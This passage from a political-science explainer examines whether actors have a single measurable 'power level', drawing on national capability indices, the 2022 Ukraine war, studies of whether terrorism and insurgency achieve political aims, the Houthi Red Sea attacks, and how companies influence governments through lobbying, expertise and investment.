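For the same reason, Baldwin rejects the advice that a prudent government should always prepare for the worst. Savings large enough for a catastrophe will also cover a small emergency, but political resources prepared for the worst case can be a handicap in other situations. A country that stores enough food for a seven-year famine will find it harder to refuse when poor countries ask for food aid, and one that prepares to live without imports may weaken its position in trade talks.

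Using a resource can also reduce its later value. The United States is central to the world's payment systems because so much business passes through the dollar and through banks it regulates. It has used this position to impose severe sanctions, including on foreign firms that deal with its targets. Kitchen notes that this has led to calls for alternative payment systems and reserve currencies. A count of resources on a given date doesn't show how many times their owner can use them.

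A high success rate also does not necessarily mean that a resource is effective. Scholars often say that it is easier to deter someone from acting than to compel them to act. Baldwin thinks this is mostly because people speak of deterrence when the unwanted act was already unlikely, as a nuclear attack is, and of compulsion when the act they want was unlikely. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of attacking this year if nobody threatens it. A perfect deterrent raises the chance of peace from 98% to 100%, so its power in Dahl's formula is only 0.02. That small change may be well worth paying for, but most years would have been peaceful without the deterrent.

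Baldwin treats fungibility as a matter of degree. He proposes that analysts of international politics start by assuming that each resource works only in particular situations, and revise that assumption where they find evidence of fungibility. Wars between states are the most promising place to look for such evidence, because troops and industry directly affect the result, both sides are doing roughly the same thing, and there is often a clear winner.

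### The Composite Index of National Capability

The best-known index of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, an academic project that collects data on wars since 1816. The index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's score is the unweighted average of its six shares, each calculated as a share of the total for all states. Baldwin considers CINC more useful than most such indices because its makers developed it for military questions and researchers have usually applied it to them.

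The table shows the calculation for two invented states.

| Share of the world total | State P | State Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 10% | 4% |
| Iron and steel production | 2% | 15% |
| Energy consumption | 4% | 14% |
| Military spending | 3% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 15% | 7% |
| **CINC score** | **9%** | **9%** |

P is a populous farming country with a large army. Q is an industrial country that has fewer than half as many soldiers but spends more than eight times as much on each. CINC scores them as equals because it counts a percentage point of the world's population as much as a percentage point of its steel production. Most people would expect Q to win a long war between them.

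Researchers usually compare two states using the capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores. For P and Q it is 0.5. If one state scores 9% and the other 3%, the first state's ratio is 0.75.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes. These disputes include wars and lesser confrontations in which one state threatens or displays force against another. Carroll and Kenkel found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing".

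Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. They trained a model on past disputes to learn how the two sides' resources were related to the outcome, rather than fixing a formula in advance. The weight of each component can vary with the circumstances, so extra soldiers, for instance, can count for little against an opponent that produces far more steel. The score predicted outcomes roughly ten times as well as the capability ratio.

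So the material resources of states do contain information about who will prevail, and the capability ratio leaves out most of it. This supports counting resources, but only to a limited extent, because ten times a very small improvement may still be modest. For example, if the ratio removed 2% of the error in guessing, a measure ten times better would remove 20% and leave 80%.

CINC gives each state one number regardless of its opponent. The new Dispute Outcome Expectations score describes a pair of states, and the scores for different pairs need not fit a single ranking, so it is no longer a power level. Carroll and Kenkel improved the forecasts by letting the value of one side's resources depend on what the other side had, as Baldwin's argument would suggest.

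The capability ratio may fail partly because of the cases it is tested on. Many disputes end in stalemate, which is hard to predict from relative strength. A much weaker state will also often give way before any dispute begins, so the weak states that do end up in disputes are more likely than others to have some advantage that CINC leaves out, such as a powerful ally or a greater interest in the matter. A single score might predict quite well who gets their way in general and still do badly on this sample. Showing that it does predict well in general would require evidence about confrontations that never took place.

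The choice of measure also affects what researchers conclude about the causes of war. In 2008 Reed and colleagues studied how the risk of conflict depends on whether the state with most of the power also gets most of the benefits. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their own measure and, unlike the original study, found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power. They also repeated 18 other analyses of pairs of states in which power was a background variable. Replacing the standard measure with theirs usually improved the fit, both to the data used to build each model and to data held back for testing.

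### Subtracting the costs

We could still give each state a single score but choose a better measure. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that most calculations of power use gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. These count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. A large population supplies soldiers and workers, but it also has to be fed, policed and protected, which may take most of a poor country's output. Beckley wants to measure what is left, which he calls net resources.

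Since no one has full accounts of this kind for every country, he uses a simple proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Suppose one country has a GDP of 100 and 100 people, and another has a GDP of 50 and 10 people. The first produces 1 per person and scores 100 × 1 = 100. The second produces 5 per person and scores 50 × 5 = 250. The second country scores 2.5 times as high, although its economy is half the size.

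The proxy equals GDP squared divided by population, so at a given GDP, each extra person lowers a country's score. In CINC, an extra person raises the score, and one who lives in a city raises it twice, because CINC counts both total and urban population. The two indices therefore disagree most about countries with many poor people.

Nineteenth-century China was such a country. Britain defeated it in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, although China had a far larger population and a larger economy. China used most of its output to feed its people, and its government had to hold a vast territory and, during the second war, fight the enormous Taiping rebellion. Britain produced much more per person and could send steam-powered warships to the other side of the world. China's defeats are puzzling if we compare gross size, but much less puzzling if we compare net resources. Beckley finds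 that his measure also predicts the winners of wars and disputes in general better than gross indicators do, and he argues that it reveals weaknesses in present-day China.

The Opium Wars also fit Baldwin's account. Britain wanted trading rights, open ports and Hong Kong Island, and it could get them by attacking from the coast and the rivers, where its navy was most useful. It didn't try to govern China, and its lead in net resources probably wouldn't have been enough for that. Beckley's measure explains why Britain had so much to spend on the war, but explaining its victory also requires knowing what it was trying to do.

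The proxy also depends on accurate GDP figures, and it magnifies their errors by squaring them. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated the base for their calculations. He says no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, yet its score on Beckley's measure would have risen to more than three and a half times its previous level.

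### When one number is good enough

National indices still have some value. Baldwin accepts that countries with a large GDP can probably influence more people on more issues than countries with a small one, other things being equal. Kitchen grants that combining resources might be possible if a single issue dominated international politics, because one could then weight each resource by its effect on that issue.

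Many theories of the balance of power assume something like this. Baldwin finds that they usually score states by their ability to win wars, although few theorists say so. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is an exception. He defines power largely in military terms and ranks armies above navies and air forces because armies can conquer and control land, which he considers states' supreme political objective. Baldwin disagrees with much of Mearsheimer's theory but praises it for stating its premises openly, and a reader who accepts those premises has a reason to score states with one number.

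Errors in a power score also matter less over long periods. A historian who wants to know which states could fight great wars over two centuries has many cases, so some of the errors will cancel out, but a foreign minister has only the case at hand. Baldwin says that to estimate Guatemala's power, one has to know whether the question concerns a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. Kitchen says scholars built indices like CINC to find broad patterns in the behaviour of major powers, with mixed success, and he thinks it is a mistake to use them to predict whether a state can impose its will.

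He is more favourable to indices that cover one field. They work best in economics, finance and technology, where most of the components have a price. Military power is harder to measure, because combining ships, tanks, satellites and cyber units into one figure requires some idea of which war they are for. Even within a field, anyone building such an index must still decide whether to measure a country's rank, the gap between it and its rivals, or its distance from the leader. A country ranked second in a technology may be almost level with the first or far behind it.

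Military spending, one of CINC's six components, can make the index misleading even when the figures are correct. Kitchen points out that spending measures what a country puts in, not what it gets out. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all increase it without adding anything to a country's forces. It also leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. Officials who start to judge themselves by such a figure may adopt policies that improve it without improving their ability to prevail. Kitchen compares this to a person who stops thinking about health and concentrates on the step count on a fitness tracker.

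Judgements about policy can enter an index as well. In the 1970s Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, rated forty countries with the formula

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue a national strategy. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Baldwin explains that Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans to expand their influence, so the Soviet Union got 0.8 and the United States 0.3. Because S is part of a multiplier, giving the United States the Soviet mark would have raised its total by half its material score. Near the end of his book, Cline described the strategy he wanted the United States to adopt and admitted that it had been implicit in his earlier analysis.

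The Soviet Union dissolved sixteen years after Cline published these scores. Its military strength had been a poor guide to its future, partly because of what that strength cost. Baldwin uses the Soviet case to show that a country can lose economic power partly because it is gaining military power. Beckley subtracts liabilities to account for this.

Publishers of modern rankings are more open about their choices. The 2025 Asia Power Index, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries on eight measures. Economic capability and military capability each count for 17.5% of the total, economic relationships for 15%, and the other five measures, including diplomatic and cultural influence, for 10% each. A 10-point lead in military capability therefore offsets a 17.5-point deficit in cultural influence. Dahl could not find this kind of exchange rate between students and parked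 cars. The institute had to choose exchange rates between its measures to produce a ranking, and Kitchen regards all such choices as essentially arbitrary.

### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many US officials expected Kyiv, the capital, to fall within days. By early April, Russia had withdrawn its forces from around the city.

The single scores would have led to the same prediction the officials made. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population, about nine times its GDP and about two and a half times its GDP per person. On Beckley's measure, Russia led by more than twenty to one. One failure doesn't refute a measure that gives only probabilities, and the officials made the same mistake with far more detailed information than any index contains.

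That March, Scott Berrier, who led the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Will is hard to measure, but Baldwin's advice to include commitment in the estimate beforehand applies as much to the defender as to the attacker. A score based on Ukraine's own resources also leaves out the help it had from other countries, although most of the aid arrived after the battle for Kyiv.

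Both of Baldwin's explanations fit the Russian side. Russia used its forces badly, sending long columns of vehicles towards Kyiv without adequate supplies. Some of its resources were also suited to other tasks. Its nuclear weapons helped to deter NATO countries from sending their own troops, but were no use for capturing Kyiv and installing a government that Ukrainians would obey. Russia could still do great harm, and its forces destroyed much of the city of Mariupol during the same spring.

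## Insurgents and terrorists: damage compared with political results

Insurgents and terrorists have far fewer resources than the states they fight, yet some have done enormous damage and a few have driven out armies many times their size. Insurgents are armed groups that try to overthrow a government or break away from it. Most researchers define terrorists as non-government groups that attack civilians for political ends, which many insurgents also do.

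### How a weak attacker hurts a strong state

An attacker chooses where and when to strike, so the defender has to be ready in many places all the time. If a city posts two guards at each of 1,000 crowded places, in three daily shifts, it needs 6,000 guards, but an attacker only has to get past two of them. The city is far stronger in total, but little of its strength is at the place the attacker picks. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) warned that "we only have to be lucky once" after its bomb in Brighton narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister.

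Protecting one kind of target can also move attacks to another. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The fall in hijackings therefore overstates how much safer people became. The detectors may still have been worthwhile, since attacks on a second-choice target often do less damage.

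The defender's reaction then adds to the damage. People stop travelling, companies hire guards, and governments pass new laws or send troops abroad. Some reactions also help the attacker directly. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Jones and Libicki (2008) warn that soldiers sent to fight terrorists often kill civilians, which can turn local people against the government and bring the group new recruits.

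### The cost of September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaida, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, killed 2,977 people in the United States. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 on the attacks.

Ten years later, the *New York Times*, in *One 9/11 Tally* (2011), put the cost of the deaths and physical damage at $55 billion, or about $110,000 for every dollar the plotters spent. It added $123 billion for the wider effect on the economy. About $3.1 trillion of its $3.3 trillion total was for domestic security and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, including future care for veterans. Neta Crawford, in *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2021), estimated a total of about $8 trillion, which covers another decade of spending, interest on the money borrowed, and veterans'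 care until 2050.

Depending on the estimate, the United States spent or committed between $6 million and $16 million for every dollar the plotters spent. These ratios, often quoted as a measure of what al-Qaida could do, combine losses from the deaths and destruction the attackers directly caused with later spending that depended on decisions by American leaders. Those leaders could, for instance, have chosen not to invade Iraq, which had taken no part in the attacks.

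Some of the response was predictable, however. Almost any American government would have tightened airport security and pursued al-Qaida in Afghanistan. In 2004 bin Laden claimed that he was trying to bleed the United States into bankruptcy. If a group can foresee and provoke an expensive reaction, an estimate of its capacity to harm should include part of the expense. Including the whole $8 trillion would attribute the American government's own decisions to al-Qaida.

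The plot's cost also understates the resources behind it. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the Commission's staff as estimating al-Qaida's annual budget before the attacks at $30 million, and the plotters spent their money over nearly two years. Measured against two years of that budget, the $55 billion of direct damage comes to about $900 per dollar, compared with $110,000 when only the plot's cost is counted. Afghanistan's rulers also sheltered al-Qaida, an advantage few groups could have bought.

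### Whether damage brings concessions

Al-Qaida wanted the United States to withdraw its forces from the Persian Gulf, stop supporting Israel and pro-Western Muslim rulers, and stay out of wars that killed Muslims. Abrahms (2006) reports in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* that the United States instead increased its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold, strengthened its ties with the rulers of Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and became a less impartial mediator between Israel and the Palestinians. It withdrew hundreds of soldiers from Saudi Arabia while sending about 150,000 more to the region.

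Abrahms argues that the attacks made the troop increase more likely. If he is right, al-Qaida had negative power over American withdrawal from the Gulf under Dahl's formula. A father has negative power over his son in the same sense if the son goes swimming whenever he is asked to mow the lawn.

Abrahms looked at all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. He identified 42 policy objectives from standard descriptions of the groups and found that the groups had achieved three of them, or 7%. Including four "limited successes" raises the figure to 17%. For comparison, he cites a leading study that found a 34% success rate for economic sanctions, which are widely thought to be a weak tool.

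His rules favoured the groups. He counted partial successes as successes, credited terrorism even where a peace process might have contributed, and ignored any harm the groups had done to their own cause. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, had two of the three successes. It drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out of the south of the country in 2000. The third was that of the Tamil Tigers, who had controlled parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka since 1990. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers in 2009, so only Hezbollah's two successes remain if control has to last.

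The groups did best when they wanted territory, succeeding in three of eight cases. They failed in all 22 cases where they wanted to destroy a state or transform its political system. Abrahms also found that all three successes went to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives, even limited ones.

He explains this with the theory from social psychology that people infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. A boy who sees his mother close a door and notices that the room is quieter concludes that she wanted quiet. Citizens who see a group kill civilians and spread panic likewise conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated demands are, so they see no point in making concessions.

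Russian opinion about Chechnya fits this account. During the first Chechen war (1994–1996), Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. In September 1999, bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 people, and most Russians blamed Chechens, although nobody has definitively established who was responsible. Afterwards the proportions reversed, and Russians were almost twice as likely to say that the Chechens wanted to kill Russians or spread chaos as to say that they wanted independence. This is better evidence for the theory than the comparison between groups, because some groups may attack civilians because they are too weak to fight soldiers, and that weakness could also explain why they fail.

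Another problem with Abrahms's sample is that every group in it was still active after 2001. A group that gets everything it wants usually stops fighting, so the sample excludes earlier winners such as the National Liberation Front in Algeria and EOKA, which fought British rule in Cyprus.

Jones and Libicki avoid this problem by studying how groups end. Of the 648 terrorist groups they tracked that existed between 1968 and 2006, 268 had ended, not counting those that splintered while their members carried on fighting elsewhere. The table shows the main reason each group ended.

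| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It achieved its goals | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Victory was also rare in this larger sample. About 27 groups won, which is 10% of the 268 and roughly 4% of all 648, although some of those still active in 2006 may have won since.

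The large share of groups that joined politics makes results harder to judge, because a group can gain something without winning. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were the most likely to settle. In El Salvador, the left-wing FMLN guerrillas never took the capital by force, but they signed a peace agreement in 1992, became a political party, and won the presidency in 2009. It is hard to know how much of this political success they owed to the war.

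Size also mattered. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Groups involved in an insurgency won 25% of the time and reached a settlement in nearly half of cases. This partly supports the idea of a power level, since groups with more people and weapons tended to achieve more politically.

No religious group in the study had won, and Jones and Libicki put al-Qaida's chance of overthrowing any government at close to zero. In December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that began as al-Qaida's Syrian branch, overthrew the government of Bashar al-Assad. By then it had broken with al-Qaida, limited its aims to Syria, and spent years governing much of Idlib province. It had thousands of fighters, and Assad's foreign allies were busy with other wars. Its victory is an exception to the record of religious groups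 but fits the study's findings about size and narrow goals.

### Pape, and Gould and Klor

Other researchers have concluded that terrorism often works. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Robert Pape studied eleven suicide attack campaigns between 1980 and 2001 and found that six led to significant policy changes by the target state. He called a success rate of about 50% remarkable and argued that suicide terrorism was spreading because terrorists had learned that it worked.

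Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted the same three countries (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey) and that Pape counted small concessions as victories. For example, Pape scored Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% over the period. Pape also counted Israel's 1997 release of the Hamas leader Sheikh Ahmed Yassin from prison as a success.

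In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared parts of Israel that suffered more and fewer attacks between 1988 and 2006. They found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially among groups that traditionally held right-wing views. Beyond a certain number of attacks, however, people became less willing to make concessions. Attacks also increased the vote for right-wing parties, while those parties moved to the left.

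These findings conflict less than they seem, because each study measures a different result. Abrahms asks whether groups achieved their declared aims, Pape asks whether they won any significant concession, and Gould and Klor ask whether attacks changed what voters would accept. An attack could make voters slightly more willing to give up land and bring about a small withdrawal without bringing the group any closer to destroying Israel. In Dahl's terms, these results differ in scope, since a group may have some power over voters' opinions but none over a state's existence.

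The studies also use different baselines. Gould and Klor try to estimate what Israelis would have thought without the attacks. Dahl's formula requires this comparison, but a success rate omits it. If a group has a 7% chance of winning an independent state through violence and would have had a 1% chance without it, its amount of power is 0.06, which is small but positive. If peaceful campaigning would have given it a 20% chance, violence has reduced its chances. Gould and Klor did not test whether attacks work better than non-violent methods, so their results do not show that violence was the groups' best choice.

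### Why large states lose small wars

Some weak actors do win outright, usually by fighting soldiers for control of territory. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) argues that France lost Algeria and the United States failed in Vietnam, despite overwhelming military superiority, because they had less at stake than their opponents. The small nation was fighting for its survival, but the large state faced no threat of invasion, so the war had to compete with other uses of its money, soldiers and political attention. If the large state did not win quickly, opposition at home grew until its leaders gave up.

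On this view, being much stronger than its opponent can weaken a state's commitment, because a state in no danger has less reason to keep fighting. An index that scores states higher for their size does not account for this effect.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) accepts that opposition at home can force a strong state to withdraw, but he doubts that strength determines how much a state cares about winning. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders had persuaded themselves that the safety of their empire depended on defeating two tiny republics, because Britain needed the Cape to protect the sea route to India. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. Mack's theory also does not explain why some of these wars end within months and others last for years.

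Arreguín-Toft thinks the answer lies in how the two sides' strategies interact. To test this, he measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and called one side strong if its product was at least ten times the other's. He then halved the strong side's product because large states have commitments elsewhere, which left a threshold of five to one.

In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying population by troops for each country, and then halving the American result, still leaves the American figure about 50 times as large. But multiplying the two quantities exaggerates differences in size, so the threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent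 would count as strong.

Arreguín-Toft distinguishes direct strategies, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, from indirect strategies, which aim to break its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, in which fighters avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through attacks on civilians. He counts some bombing campaigns as barbarism.

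When both sides fight directly, the larger army usually defeats the smaller one. When both fight indirectly, the strong side attacks the population that shelters and feeds the guerrillas. But when one side fights directly and the other indirectly, the strong side can't use its full strength, and the war lasts long enough for opposition to grow at home.

The strong side won 76% of the wars in which the two sides used the same approach. The weak side won 63% of the wars in which they used opposite approaches. These wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which makes weak actors look somewhat more successful than they were. A stalemate may be enough for a country under invasion, but it is a disappointing result for rebels who want independence.

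In a later book with the same title, Arreguin-Toft extended the data to 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. The strong side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell with each half-century. The table shows this decline alongside the earlier article's data on the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches.

| Period | Wars the strong side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
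| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| From 1950 to the late 1990s | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The stronger side won most of the conflicts over the two centuries, but slightly less than half of those after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes the change to the spread of guerrilla methods, especially those of Mao Zedong in China, while the large powers were preparing for tank battles in Europe.

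His own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If the strong side had won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach and 37% of the others in every period, the changing mix of strategies would have lowered its overall success rate by about 6 points, from about 74% in the first period to about 67% in the last. The actual fall was 39 points. Something else must have made strong states less successful, whatever strategies the two sides used. Arreguín-Toft discusses several possible causes, including nationalism, the spread of modern weapons and the superpowers' support for opposite sides during the Cold War.

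His cases also show that military success doesn't always bring control. In Vietnam, American forces won most of the large battles, and he considers North Vietnam militarily defeated by 1969. Its leaders reduced the fighting and waited, expecting American voters to force a withdrawal, which came in 1973. In Algeria, the French army used torture to break the insurgents' network in the capital in 1957. When the torture became public, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, which became independent in 1962.

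A foreign power that wants to run a country has to succeed at many tasks at once, while guerrillas who want it to leave may only have to survive until it does. The Taliban lost power to a much stronger American-led coalition in 2001 and regained it in 2021, after the coalition had decided to leave.

### Houthi attacks in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, have controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in and around the Red Sea and demanded that Israel end its war in Gaza and let in more aid. By January 2025, according to the Associated Press, they had targeted more than 100 ships, sunk two and killed four sailors.

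The wider damage was much larger. Many shipping companies rerouted their vessels around southern Africa, which added about ten days to a voyage between Asia and northern Europe. The Suez Canal Authority reported that the number of ships using the canal fell from more than 26,000 in 2023 to about 13,200 in 2024, and its revenue from $10.25 billion to $3.99 billion. The chance of being hit on any one voyage was well below 1%, but that was enough to change owners' and insurers' decisions. As after September 11, much of the cost came from other people's responses to the danger.

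Egypt lost more than $6 billion in Suez Canal revenue in a year, although the Houthis weren't trying to influence it. Israel lost almost all traffic through its small Red Sea port at Eilat, but most of its trade goes through the Mediterranean. Israel kept fighting in Gaza until a ceasefire in January 2025, resumed the war in March, and agreed to another ceasefire in October. There is little evidence that the attacks on shipping brought about either agreement.

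The United States also had trouble turning force into control. Between March and May 2025 it struck more than 1,000 targets in Yemen, at a reported cost of over $1 billion. Oman then mediated an agreement in which the United States stopped bombing and the Houthis promised to leave American ships alone. The agreement did not cover Israel or ships that the Houthis linked to Israel, and in July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships within a few days.

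The Houthis could close a trade route to many ships, and the United States could destroy a great deal of Houthi equipment, but neither could make the other do everything it wanted. The Houthis did get the bombing to stop, and they kept control of Sanaa. They governed northern Yemen, where they could collect taxes and command an army, but they controlled nothing in Gaza, the place their demands concerned.

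### How states prevent attacks

Prominent attacks make attackers seem to succeed more often than they do. The British government's 2023 counterterrorism strategy reported that police and intelligence agencies had disrupted 39 late-stage plots since March 2017. About 14 attacks took place in Britain over roughly the same period, so the authorities stopped nearly three-quarters of the plots that got that far. Officials decide what counts as a late-stage plot and have some reason to overcount, but the figure also leaves out plans that people abandoned early for fear of arrest.

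States are less successful at stopping smaller attacks. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 120 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2023, 98 of them completed. Separatists carried out most of the completed attacks, largely against property in Corsica. The authorities stopped nine of the 14 jihadist attacks, which more often aim to kill.

Police can do this because they can act before the attackers reach the target. A group planning an attack has to find recruits, raise money, communicate and keep everyone quiet, and a mistake at any of these stages may expose it. Choosing the target gives the group an advantage only at the end, and before then the police may need only one informant to stop it. Even so, a country with a 90% chance of stopping each plot would have an 88% chance of missing at least one out of twenty independent plots.

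The resources that work best against these groups also differ from those that dominate rankings of national power. An aircraft carrier, for example, adds a lot to a country's military score but is of very little help in finding a small cell in a rented flat. In Jones and Libicki's data, police and intelligence agencies ended nearly six times as many groups as armies did. Police officers live in the towns where the groups operate and know the people there. Armies did better against large, well-armed groups in insurgencies, but still defeated only 19% of them.

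Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that wanted to establish a utopian society, was rich, had thousands of followers and recruited trained scientists. In 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands. The police then arrested its leaders, and the sect came no closer to ruling Japan.

A single power level would be misleading for a group like Aum. A level high enough to warn the Tokyo police would greatly exaggerate Aum's chance of governing Japan, while one low enough to reflect that chance would give the police no reason to worry. The same problem applies to al-Qaida in 2001, which could kill thousands of Americans but could not get the United States to leave the Gulf.

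## Companies and governments: influence without force

Companies often shape the laws they have to obey, even though they rarely have armies today and a government can tax them, fine them or shut them out of the country. Russia, for example, banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. A ranking of actors by their ability to use force would leave out this influence and put even a small state above the largest company.

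Part of the explanation is that closing a company harms it without getting the government what it usually wants from companies, such as jobs, tax revenue, medicines or software. The threat of closure can help a government get these things, but like Dahl's threat to fail Jones, it stops being useful once carried out.

Companies can influence governments by lobbying officials, funding politicians, supplying knowledge that officials lack, running services that the state needs, and deciding where to invest. A company can be strong in one of these ways and weak in the others. The only maker of a vaccine may have great influence over a health ministry without employing any lobbyists, but that influence won't help it much in a dispute about banking rules.

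### Lobbying and donations

Businesses account for about 85% of the money spent on lobbying American state and federal governments, according to *The Political Role of Business Leaders* (Hersh, 2023). For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years each to find out what lobbying achieves. They grouped everyone who wanted the same result into one side, added up each side's money, lobbyists, members and other resources, and recorded which side got its way.

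Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the comparison was possible, about what would be expected by chance.

One of the failures was a campaign by telephone companies to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported the campaign and nobody organized against it. In May 2000 the House of Representatives passed the bill with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ended before the Senate passed it. By the next session the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill no longer had a chance of passing.

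Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak link between resources and success. Rich companies often work with much poorer groups, as the telephone companies did with consumer organizations, and everyone on a side wins or loses together. A well-funded campaign also tends to provoke well-funded opponents, so most of the contests were fairly even.

For this second reason, lobbying could matter a great deal even though the bigger spender wins only half the time. Suppose two sides each have a 50% chance of winning, but either side's chance would fall to 10% if it alone stopped lobbying. Lobbying then adds 0.4 to each side's chance, a large amount of power by Dahl's formula.

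On twelve issues, the side that wanted change had far more resources than its opponents, and policy changed on five of them (42%). Policy changed on 41% of all 98 issues, so the extra resources made no visible difference. On seven issues, the defenders of existing policy had far more resources, and they succeeded on six. These numbers are small, but they suggest that resources are more useful for blocking change than for bringing it about.

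Support from the president seems to have mattered more. Policy changed significantly on eight of the twelve issues where the administration opposed the existing policy, but on only three of the eighteen where the administration defended it. Part of this difference may arise because presidents choose fights they expect to win. In one case, though, campaigners wanted to allow cheap copies of AIDS drugs for use in Africa, and drug companies with more resources opposed them. After Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill, President Clinton introduced it by executive order.

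Donations are harder to study because companies often give to politicians who already agree with them. Hersh describes research that gets around this by looking at very close elections, where luck largely decides the winner. If donations bought valuable favours, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it has funded narrowly wins, but the researchers found no such effect. They could still have missed smaller favours, since a tax break worth $10 million would add only 0.01% to the value of a $100 billion company.

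### Knowledge and services that governments lack

An official who wants to limit a pollutant needs to know how much it would cost to remove, and the people who know best usually work for the companies that produce it. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes how governments refer technical questions to committees of experts, many of whom are managers or company appointees. This favours business even if every expert is honest, because the committee sees the problem mainly from the companies' side.

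AI companies have a similar advantage. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method. This made it harder for outside bodies to oversee the company's work.

The advantage shrinks when someone else has the facts. One of the 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* concerned sulphur in petrol. A report showed that reducing it would cut harmful emissions much more than other measures, such as redesigning engines. Carmakers and environmentalists both supported a limit, and the oil refiners who opposed it had trouble arguing against the evidence. The limit took effect, and the next administration extended it to diesel.

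A company can also influence a state by controlling a service that the state needs. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. By Musk's account, he refused an urgent request to switch on the service around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He could affect a military operation without commanding any soldiers, but he didn't control Ukraine's war aims or laws.

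Such a company's influence depends on how quickly the state could replace it. A ministry that can change its software supplier in a month has little to fear from the current one, but an army at war can't wait years for new satellites. The company usually depends on the state too. AI companies need electricity and advanced chips, and Singh and Reuel point out that governments can restrict access to both.

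### The fear of losing investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business would have a privileged position in politics even if it did no lobbying. In a market economy, private managers decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. A government can forbid certain actions, but it can't simply order managers to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. If companies stop investing, people lose their jobs, and many of them blame the government at the next election. Politicians therefore consider how business will react before they propose anything.

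Suppose a country taxes 100 units of company profits at 20% and raises 20 units. If it increases the rate to 25% and nothing else changes, it will raise 25 units. But if companies then move a fifth of their profits abroad, only 80 units remain, and the country again raises 20. A finance minister who expects more than a fifth of the profits to leave will see no point in the increase, even if no company has made a threat or knows that the minister considered it.

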